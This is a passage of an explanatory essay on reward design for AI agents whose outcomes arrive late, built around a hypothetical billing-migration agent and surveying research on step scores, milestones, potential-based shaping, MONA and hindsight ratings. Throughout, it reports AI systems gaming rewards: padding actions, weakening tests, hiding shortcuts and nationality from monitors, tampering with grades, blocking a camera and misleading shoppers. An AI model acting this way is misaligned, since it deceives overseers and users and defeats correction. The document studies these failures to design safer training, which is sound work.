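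An overseer who needs step scores should therefore try a plain prompt first, and use a more complicated method only if there is evidence that it ranks actions better. But QVal doesn't show that an agent trained on the prompted scores would outperform one trained on the others. It tests only the order of the scores, while training also depends on their size. For example, two methods can both rank the date conversions correctly even if one scores them 0.90 and 0.89 and the other scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Noise could easily hide the smaller difference.

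The reference policy can also be too strong for the agent in training. Suppose the billing agent could write its own conversion program, which a strong agent would do well 80% of the time and the billing agent 20% of the time. With the strong agent as the reference, QVal would favour a score that recommends writing the program, because the strong agent would do better that way than with either existing conversion. The billing agent would do worse than with either.

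Above all, QVal tests scores on actions that nobody has optimised to get a high score. The scorer that Cheng and colleagues trained for mathematics shows how much this matters. Its F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench was a record at the time. When it chose the best of 1,024 answers to each problem on a standard mathematics test, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.6%. But when Cheng and colleagues used it for training in the usual way, performance collapsed after 25 steps.

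### How summed scores reward padding

Training maximises total reward, so an agent that earns a score for every action can raise its total by taking more actions. Suppose three actions score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 2.1. Ten extra harmless actions at 0.9 each would raise the total to 11.1, even though the mistake that scored 0.3 is still there, but the minimum score would remain 0.3.

The sum can also hide a serious fault. For example, an honest migration of 30 actions that score 0.95 each would total 28.5. In another run, the agent might weaken the invoice test, an action the scorer correctly gives 0.1, but also take 39 harmless actions that score 0.9 each, for a total of 35.2. Training on the sum would favour the second run. Training on the minimum would favour the honest one, because its lowest score is 0.95 rather than 0.1.

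Cheng and colleagues found this kind of failure in mathematics. In one example, a model wrote three steps about how it would approach a problem, then a solution that contained errors. The introductory steps scored well and the solution steps scored badly, so summed scores made the introductory steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely. The model learned to describe an approach without solving anything. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

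Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, because those steps led to the mistake. Steps after it get zero, because they don't affect the minimum. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted sum that gives lower scores much more weight. At the setting Cheng and colleagues used, a step that scores 0.3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores 0.9.

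The researchers trained the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 problems. When trained with the minimum rule and without the correct answers, the model averaged 49.3% on the five tests. Training on the correct answers alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. These results come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what would happen if training continued for too long.

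The minimum rule may suit agents less than it suits mathematics. The billing agent's wrong query at action 5 did almost no harm because the agent soon repaired it, but it could still set the minimum for the whole run. Adding up changes in the chance of success would also keep padding from raising the score, and a repaired mistake would not lower it. If the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and then returns to 0.6, the changes add up to zero, as they do for ten extra actions that leave it at 0.6. But the sum is only as accurate as the estimates, and the agent could still learn to take actions that the scorer overrates.

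### Some correct answers help, but training can still collapse

With step scores alone, the minimum rule delayed gaming but didn't stop it. At training step 270, the model's step scores rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. It had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Such a reply contains no mistake, and a scorer that reads from left to right can't detect that no solution will follow. The minimum rule penalises an agent for its worst action, so it can favour an agent that does nothing. A billing agent could score well by listing the database tables and then stopping.

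To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers on a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and kept the step scores on every problem. Training then stayed about as stable as with rewards for correct answers alone, and the average on the five tests rose to 53.3%. Most of the 5-point gain over rewarding answers alone came from one test of 40 competition problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. But the mixture also did better with the two other models they tried, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

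The mixture could still fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training collapsed at step 365, four steps after the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer checker contributed to the problem by accepting these solutions, and the step scorer didn't penalize them because its training data contained nothing similar. Cheng and colleagues tried counting such solutions as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed.

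For the migration, a tenth of the runs would need a real 30-day reconciliation, while the rest could use step scores alone. The firm would also have to keep the agent from tampering with those reconciliations. Cheng and colleagues could check answers immediately, so their experiments don't show what happens when verified outcomes arrive a month later, after the policy has changed.

### Splitting, merging and appending steps

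Dividing by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem either. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that was 60% a verdict on the whole solution and 40% the share of its steps that the scorer marked correct. If four of five steps are correct, that share is 80%. Splitting each correct step into five raises it to 95% (20 of 21) without changing the mathematics. Models learned to do this, breaking simple operations into far too many steps.

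Another rule had the opposite effect, and models learned to put everything into one step. The rule divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps, so each step of a correct ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single step earned 1. Cheng and colleagues saw the same result when the baseline they subtracted penalised solutions with more steps, even when their steps scored equally well. In both cases, the scorer could no longer grade the solution step by step.

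A software agent, too, can partly decide what counts as an action. The billing agent could run ten small commands or put them all in one script. A harness can count tool calls, but a reward that depends on the count still gives the agent a reason to split or merge its work.

Rahman and colleagues also saw models end their answers with an unrelated problem they had already solved. The scorer graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real test fell almost to zero. This stopped when the models were allowed only one answer, with no text after it.

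With this restriction, their best scorer worked well in training. It explained its verdict on each step before judging the whole solution, and that final verdict set a single advantage for every token in the solution. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 43.9% for one trained on correct answers. On three of the tests, Rahman and colleagues also tried using the step verdicts directly, keeping the advantage only for correct steps in solutions with above-average rewards and incorrect steps in solutions with below-average rewards. This raised the average from 41.1% to 44.0%, but it also led models to split their work into more steps when extra steps weren't penalized. Most of the benefit of checking each step may therefore be available without rewarding the agent for each step.

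### Penalising what the agent writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a shortcut that the action alone doesn't. Before action 33, the billing agent might write that it will increase the permitted error because the test keeps failing. Developers may be tempted to lower its reward for writing this.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model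 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 it took at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better, when it was taking more shortcuts and hiding more of them.

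In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in what the model wrote, though one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cited the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

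The firm can still penalise the edit to the invoice test at action 33, because the edit shows up in the files whatever the agent writes about it. It can also use the agent's reasoning to decide which runs to audit, as long as the agent's reward doesn't depend on that reasoning.

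## Reward checked milestones while the outcome is pending

An overseer can check much of an agent's work from the traces it leaves, without reading the agent's reasoning. A milestone is an intermediate state of the task that a program or a person can verify, such as a database that holds every customer record. The firm can check milestones within minutes and reward the billing agent for reaching them, while it waits 30 days for the outcome of the invoices.

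### What a milestone measures

A milestone check grades only the state that an agent's actions produce, whereas a learned scorer grades the actions themselves. Suppose one agent copies the customer records with a single script and another uses ten commands, running one of them twice. If the two databases end up identical, both agents get the same reward. An agent therefore can't increase its reward by splitting, merging or padding the work. The agent that ran the wrong query at action 5 isn't penalized for it either, because it repaired the mistake.

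Milestone checks assign credit more coarsely, however. If a check first passes after action 20, it doesn't show which of the 20 actions made that possible. A check also misses any harm outside the state it inspects, so an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger can still pass every check on the database.

Someone also has to choose the milestones. *MileGPO* (2026) infers them from finished runs, treating states that recur in successful runs as candidate milestones and states that recur in failed runs as candidate traps. But a successful run also passes through states that aren't progress. The billing agent might open the same help page in every successful migration without learning anything from it. Credit based on these milestones was noisy until the method also weighted them by reliability. A list of milestones could also help the agent, since *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving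 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that web agents often fall into useless loops when they fail to identify the next milestone.

### Milestones for the billing migration

The firm's first list might look like the left column of this table. An agent could pass every check on it without bringing the migration any closer to correct invoices.

| Milestone | How to pass without progress | Stronger check |
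|---|---|---|
| The agent has listed the old tables | Write an invented list | Compare the list with the old database's own catalogue |
| The new database has as many customers as the old one | Insert blank or duplicate rows | Compare every field for 200 customers chosen after the copy |
| All dates are in the new format | Swap the day and month | Compare dates with a sample that a person read from the original invoices |
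| The invoice test passes | Widen the permitted error | Run a copy of the test that the agent can't edit |
| Invoices for a past month are correct | Copy the old invoices across | Use a month whose invoices the agent has never had access to |

The worse date conversion also passes the format check, so the agent can earn the reward for it without trying to cheat. The stronger checks compare the agent's work with something it can't alter or predict. They take more work, because someone has to read the original invoices and keep a month of them hidden.

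### Paying for steps or only for the goal

A reward based on good checks can still teach an agent the wrong behavior. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a web agent that earns points for separate steps, such as filling in a field, and learns to fill in fields over and over without ever submitting the form. Rewarding the steps only if the whole task succeeds would fix this, but early in training almost every run fails, so the agent would again have almost nothing to learn from.

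Verma presents this as a design rule and gives no results from a web agent, but saw similar problems in other training. One project trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. At first, only fixes that passed the tests earned a reward, and within 30 training steps the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. Later versions added points for activity, such as running commands and changing code. Training became stable, but the average reward stayed flat at just under 0.2, and only about 5% of runs passed any test. The activity points may not be the main reason for the weak results, since Verma changed several other settings between versions and also blames the model's size and the small set of about 280 bugs.

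One search agent earned points for correct answers, and extra points for grounding its answers in the search results and for avoiding costly or redundant searches. Its training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma recommends dividing rewards into three classes according to when they pay:

- Structural rewards and penalties always apply. They cover valid commands, safety rules and repeated identical actions.
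- Progress rewards pay when a check of the state confirms real progress. A form field has to contain the correct value, and clicking on it earns nothing.
- Extras, such as a bonus for using few steps, pay only after verified progress or success.

In the migration, the agent would always lose points for repeating a failed command. It would gain points when the sampled customer records matched. It could earn a bonus for using few actions only if those records matched, because otherwise it could collect the bonus by stopping at once.

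This division keeps some reward available early in training, but if an agent earns reward every time it reaches a verified milestone, it can collect more by repeating the same one. For example, it could load the customer records, delete them and load them again.

### A bonus that cancels out

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. If each metre gained earns one point, a circle that goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points every lap.

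Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ. For the migration, it could be the share of milestones that currently hold. After each action, the agent receives

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. With γ set to 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Loading the customer records earns points, and deleting them costs the same number. Over the 40 actions, the bonuses add up to

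[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₄₀) − Φ(s₃₉)] = Φ(s₄₀) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A loop ends in the state where it began, so its rewards add up to zero. On a lap, the agent riding the bicycle would gain 10 points on the way out and lose 10 on the way back.

The designer also sets the potential to zero when the run ends. The last bonus then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This sum is the same for every run from the same starting point, so it can't change which policy is best. With γ below 1, the terms in the middle still cancel, because each bonus counts for γ times as much as the one before it.

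In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of earlier bonuses to rewards that aren't potential-based, and show how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. They also prove that the potential-based form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy optimal.

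If the total never changes, the benefit must come from when the agent receives the reward. An agent that reaches a milestone at action 12 gets its points then and loses them at the end of the run. From any point in the run, the reward still to come is the outcome minus the current potential. The potential therefore works as a baseline that varies with the situation, much like a value function. Basic GRPO doesn't benefit, because it uses only each run's total, and the bonuses add the same amount to every total.

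### What the theorem doesn't cover

Under the theorem, whichever policy is best under the original reward stays best, even if that reward is flawed. If the firm uses the automated invoice test as the outcome, weakening the test at action 33 is still the best policy after the firm adds milestone bonuses. The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may never find. A misleading potential can slow the agent's learning or leave it stuck with a poor policy.

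The theorem no longer protects against tampering with a milestone check once the firm uses milestones in place of the pending outcome. Suppose the agent inserts blank rows to pass the customer count and earns 0.2. If the firm subtracts the 0.2 at the end of the run, and training counts the subtraction in full, the agent gains nothing. But the real outcome arrives 30 days later, and the firm may want to train the agent tonight. It can subtract the points now, but then every run has the same total until the invoices come in. Or it can let the agent keep them, but then faking the customer count earns as much as copying the customers.

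### Keeping the points on purpose

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the theorem's guarantee. They built 1,170 training tasks in seven areas, including data engineering, security and quantum computing. For each task, a program generates the complete correct answer, such as a shop's clean sales database, and then damages the files the agent receives. The agent has to repair them. Since the correct answer exists from the start, another program can compare the agent's files with it after every turn.

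The potential is a weighted sum of scores for intermediate states, and no state can score higher than the states it depends on. If this rule applied to the migration, and 60% of the dates were correct, the invoices could get at most 0.6, even if 90% of their totals happened to match. The agent's total reward is

reward = 1 if the task passes + 0.25 × final potential

A run that passes earns 1.25 and a run that fails earns at most 0.25, so a failed run can never outscore a successful one. But an agent that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. An agent that never passes but always ends almost complete would average almost 0.25, while one that passes 19% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing usable would average 0.24. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the gap in pass rates is below 20 percentage points.

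They accept this risk because group-based training has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group fails. In 24 groups of eight attempts at the sales database task, all 192 attempts failed, but the final potentials differed within every group. To limit gaming, they tried 14 ways of cheating on each task, such as submitting an empty file or a copy of the input, and accepted the task only if every one scored zero. They also kept the grading code out of the agent's files. An overseer could test the migration's milestones the same way before training on them.

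Hu and colleagues trained three open models, which improved on most tests. On 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 passed 16% of attempts, up from 12%, and solved five tasks at least once in five attempts, up from three. On 18 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its pass rate rose from 4% to 10%. The larger GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 29% to 37% on those tasks, but the number it solved at least once in five attempts did not increase, so it mainly became more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

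These comparisons show the effect of the whole training programme. To isolate the reward's effect, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in several ways and tested each version on the same 18 professional tasks.

| Training reward | Mean score | Tasks solved in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| Final verdict only | 0.25 | 1 | 16.7 |
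| Verdict plus change in potential | 0.29 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Verdict plus potential at every turn | 0.29 | 1 | 9.7 |

Training on the final outcome alone didn't improve the mean score, and it took longer because the trainer had to discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. Adding a progress reward raised the mean score by 0.04, whether the agent was rewarded at every turn for the potential itself or for changes in it. The two versions differed by one solved task, which means little. But rewarding the potential itself rewarded the agent for staying in a good state, and its runs became longer, with more of them reaching the length limit before the agent submitted anything.

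The firm can't copy this method directly because nobody has a correct version of the migrated database in advance. The nearest substitute is the past month that the firm would use for replay.

### Early stand-ins for a late outcome

Medical researchers have long faced the question of when an early measurement can replace a late outcome. They call such a measurement a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for one:

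P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The treatment may affect the outcome only in ways that the surrogate captures, so once the surrogate's value is known, knowing the treatment must not help predict the outcome.

The check that dates are in the new format fails this criterion. Every run passes it, but the chance of success still depends on which date conversion the run used, so the firm can't use the check to choose a conversion. Whether a surrogate is valid also depends on the treatment. The invoice test might be a good surrogate for comparing two ways of copying customers but useless for comparing agents that edit the test with agents that don't. Checking the criterion also requires real outcomes under both treatments, and the firm was hoping not to wait for those.

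A single surrogate rarely captures every way an action affects the outcome, so *The Surrogate Index* (Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, 2019) combines several. The method fits a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements, using older data that contain both. It then applies the model to a new experiment that has only the early measurements. In a study of job training in California, six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

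Suppose the firm has records of past migrations, each with two milestone checks and the eventual outcome. The invoices reconciled in 80% of the runs that passed both checks, 40% of those that passed one and 20% of those that passed neither. The current agent passes both checks in 40% of runs, one in 30% and neither in 30%. Its index is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.50

A newly trained version passes both in 70% of runs, only one in 20%, and neither in 10%, so its index is 0.66. The firm can calculate this on the day the runs finish.

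The method assumes that the early measurements together meet Prentice's criterion, and that they predict the outcome as well in the new experiment as they did in the old data. Training can break both assumptions. For example, the new version might pass more checks because it has learned to satisfy them without doing the work, and only 50% of its runs that pass both checks might reconcile. Its real success rate would then be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.45, a fall of 5 points, even though the index rose by 16.

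In medicine, a treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still make the outcome worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

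The firm would discover a similar problem only when the invoices came in. It therefore has to keep collecting real outcomes for each new version of the agent and recalculate the index whenever runs with the same milestone results start to reconcile less often.

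## Judge actions by their expected results, without waiting for the outcome

An overseer can also grade an action without measuring its results, by judging in advance whether it is a sensible way to do the task. For example, the billing firm's database engineer could read each of the agent's commands and estimate how much it will help produce correct invoices. This kind of grade, called foresight approval, is available immediately, and luck later in the run can't change it, so it avoids most of the noise in the 30-day outcome. But the agent can learn only what the engineer can foresee, and it may learn to write commands that look better than they are.

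### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued that developers should supervise how AI systems do their work instead of rewarding their results. They gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to break long tasks into steps they can understand and check the reasoning in each one.

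They give two reasons. Some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. And a capable system that learns from outcomes will eventually game them if corrupting the measurement is easier than doing the work. They also admit that developers will be tempted to train on outcomes anyway, because training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way have replaced those built from understandable parts.

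Grading every step isn't enough to supervise the process, though, because ordinary reinforcement learning on step scores still gives each action credit for the scores of later actions. So the billing agent could learn to take an action that does nothing useful now but makes later actions easier to fake.

### Reward each action only for itself

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that cuts this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, and the overseer supplies the foresight. The two objectives for the action at time t are:

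ordinary training: maximise rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … to the end of the run

MONA: maximise rₜ + approvalₜ

Here rₜ is any reward that arrives immediately, and approvalₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The agent completes a run as usual, and the overseer grades each action. The trainer then treats each action separately, adding its approval to its immediate reward and updating the policy as if the run had ended after that action. The other 39 actions no longer add noise to what the agent learns about action 12.

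The agent can still learn to prepare for the future. If the engineer approves of backing up the database before changing it, the agent will learn to make backups, even though a backup earns no reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of each resulting situation under that policy. If the approval instead equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action that would leave the expert best placed to finish the job.

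The MONA paper's main theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each event to everything it directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control any event on a path from its action to a reward that the training counts. In ordinary training, action 33 affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and so on to the final reward, so the agent has an incentive to control everything along the way. With MONA, the paths stop at the situation the action immediately produces, its immediate reward and its approval. Because approval is still on a path, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the engineer about what an action will do.

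### The weakened test under MONA

If the firm rewards passing the automated invoice test at the end of the run, ordinary training with an accurate value function gives the edit at action 33 a credit of +0.5. With MONA, the later pass doesn't affect the credit for action 33. If the engineer rates investigating a failed invoice at 0.7 and widening the permitted error at 0.2, the agent learns to investigate, although its runs will then pass less often.

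The agent could also split the edit into two actions that look more innocent. At action 15 it moves the permitted error into a settings file, which looks like tidying up, and at action 33 it raises the number in that file. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking that requires at least two actions "multi-step reward hacking". Ordinary training reinforces action 15 because it makes action 33 possible. With MONA, the reward for action 15 depends only on how much the engineer values tidying up. The engineer doesn't have to notice the plan, because training never rewards the agent for setting it up.

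MONA doesn't prevent gaming within one action. If the agent puts the edit and the test into a single script, the reward for passing arrives immediately and reinforces the edit. The agent might also claim in a comment that the new limit allows for rounding differences, and the engineer might believe it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each action no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. The advice is practical, since overseers often find it easier to spot a trick within one action than one spread over many.

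### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward depended on the share of the tests the program passed, with a small penalty for length.

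After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the model's program returned its input unchanged. The model scored well on its own tests but badly on separate, good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on the separate tests. Both models received the same rewards for the same work, so the difference came from whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests.

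In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

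With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant, labelled "accept" in the data, than for an English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

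In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. A model can therefore learn to hide its reasons even when nothing penalises it for stating them.

The third task used a grid of 16 squares. A simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The intended solution was to deliver one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then deliver both. The agent behaved as intended when it optimised only one action ahead with accurate approval, but it learned to block the camera when it optimised much further ahead.

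Farquhar and colleagues repeated this with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in their released data, the ordinary agent ended up gaming the task in 91.5% of runs and doing it as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked on an agent that began by blocking the camera every time, so it can remove a gaming habit as well as prevent one.

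These results are strong evidence about incentives, but weaker evidence about whether a firm could use MONA on real work. The two language-model tasks had only two actions each. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it. No person graded any actions. In the camera task, the approval came from a formula that already contained the intended solution. When the researchers added random errors to this formula, the agent had to optimise several actions ahead to finish the task, but it could still finish without learning to block the camera.

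### Gaming returns when approval depends on results

Basing approval on evidence about what an action leads to can bring back unwanted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because tone influenced the frozen copy's decisions. Training still treated each action separately, but the approval now included the reward for the later decision.

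The same objection applies to step scores based on sampled continuations or on models trained to predict outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of setting approval according to how much each one depends on results. The table applies their ranking, from safest to least safe, to a firm that uses the invoice test as its verdict.

| How the engineer sets the approval | Likely grade for weakening the test |
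|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the engineer finish the migration | Low, because it corrects no invoices |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Low, unless the agent's explanation is misleading |
| Asks expert forecasters whether the run will pass | High, because they rightly expect it to pass |
| Finishes the run personally in a simulation and checks whether it passes | High, unless the engineer notices the edit |
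| Lets the agent finish the run in a simulation | High |
| Waits for the real verdict | High, as in ordinary training |

The forecasters' prediction is more dangerous than the engineer's, even though they know more. They may see exactly why the run will pass, but the engineer learns only that it will. Their prediction would be safe to use only if they explained it and the engineer approved of the reason.

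People can't grade every action in a large training programme, so a firm would probably train a model to imitate their approval. Heath tested a simple version in the camera task. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of gaming, and Heath used the difference between them as approval. In the best run, the agent never gamed the task, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to game the task, so longer training could make it more useful or cause it to start gaming.

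### Stop an action from changing its own grade

An agent may also interfere with the approval. Suppose the engineer types each grade into a file after the agent has acted, and the agent runs a command that adds 10 to the next grade in the file. That command gets a very high grade. The engineer could prevent this by grading every command before the agent runs it, but then the agent would have to wait for each grade.

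Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid the wait. At each point, their method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent executes one, the overseer grades the other, and training uses only the graded one. If the executed action tampers with the grades, it inflates the grade of an unrelated proposal:

observed grade = true grade + c

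Here c is the effect of the tampering. Because c doesn't depend on which proposal the overseer is grading, it works like the baseline in a policy gradient. It can add noise, but on average it doesn't make any action more likely.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so it could change the feedback by moving them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered in 78% of runs. When each action was judged only by the approval it received, agents tampered in 18% or 26% of runs, depending on the algorithm. These agents tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't create opportunities to do so. Decoupling reduced the figure to 6% or 12%. An agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, still disturbed them in 6% of runs.

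They also tried penalising the agent when a detector flagged tampering. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often escaped detection, and tampered in 84% of runs.

The guarantee for decoupled approval requires tampering to raise every grade by the same amount. If the agent rewrote the engineer's guidelines to favour edits to tests, proposals to edit tests would get higher grades than others, and training would reinforce them. Decoupling also doesn't help when the engineer misjudges an action despite seeing an accurate description of it.

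### What an overseer's foresight can't teach

MONA's drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely if ever produce such a move. Go has a perfect measure of success, so ordinary training was the right choice there. In other tasks, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the measure.

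The billing agent would miss much simpler improvements. If the engineer doesn't know which of two date conversions is better, she gives both the same approval, and the agent never learns to prefer the one that succeeds 20 percentage points more often. Ordinary training would find that difference with enough runs.

The engineer also needs to know almost as much about the run as the agent does. Suppose that at action 25 the agent proposes asking the accounts department when a rounding rule changed. This could be the most useful question of the migration, or one of a hundred that sound just as reasonable and lead nowhere. To tell the difference, the engineer may have to repeat much of the first 24 actions. If the engineer rewards whatever sounds reasonable, the agent has no reason to ask the useful question instead of the others. The problem is worst for questions and experiments, because their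 value lies in information that nobody has yet.

The agent could save the engineer time by explaining each proposal. But training would then also reward persuasive explanations, including false ones the engineer can't check. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make gaming within a single action more likely.

MONA also changes only what this stage of training rewards. A model might already have long-term aims from earlier training, or develop them because thinking about the future helps it predict what the engineer will approve. It could then carry out a plan over many actions without being rewarded for it. An agent could also find the first half of a trick by chance, because that action happens to look good, and then find the second half. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for tricks, but they don't guarantee that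 it won't happen.

In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, and recommended monitoring those systems better and fixing problems as they appeared. They expected MONA to be worth the lost performance when developers can no longer trust themselves to detect gaming, or when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. A firm that can reliably catch an edit to its invoice test would lose useful performance and gain little by switching to MONA.

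### When hindsight corrects a judge

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *RLHS*. They think relying on an evaluator's foresight causes the problem, because an AI system can influence what the evaluator expects. They propose showing the evaluator what happens next before asking for a rating.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Another language model played the shopper, chose a product and rated the advice. In one version, the shopper rated the advice before seeing the result of the purchase, and the chatbot learned to mislead. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when neither did. In the other version, the shopper rated the advice after the simulation revealed whether the product met the shopper's needs. The chatbot trained this way said that none of the televisions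 had 8K resolution.

The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product that didn't meet the customer's needs, to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model from Meta, immediate ratings led to an average of −0.71 and ratings in hindsight to +0.18. Yet shoppers were more satisfied with the misleading chatbot (0.97 on a similar scale from −1 to 1) than with the better one (0.41).

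Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. The table shows average results for a newer Llama model, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
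| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots before they knew the result, so their satisfaction at that point barely helped to tell good advice from bad. The effect on flattery in the narrow sense was much smaller. On a test of how far a model changes its answers to suit the user's preferences, where lower is better, the model scored 0.667 after training with hindsight, 0.700 after training with immediate ratings and 0.685 before either kind of training.

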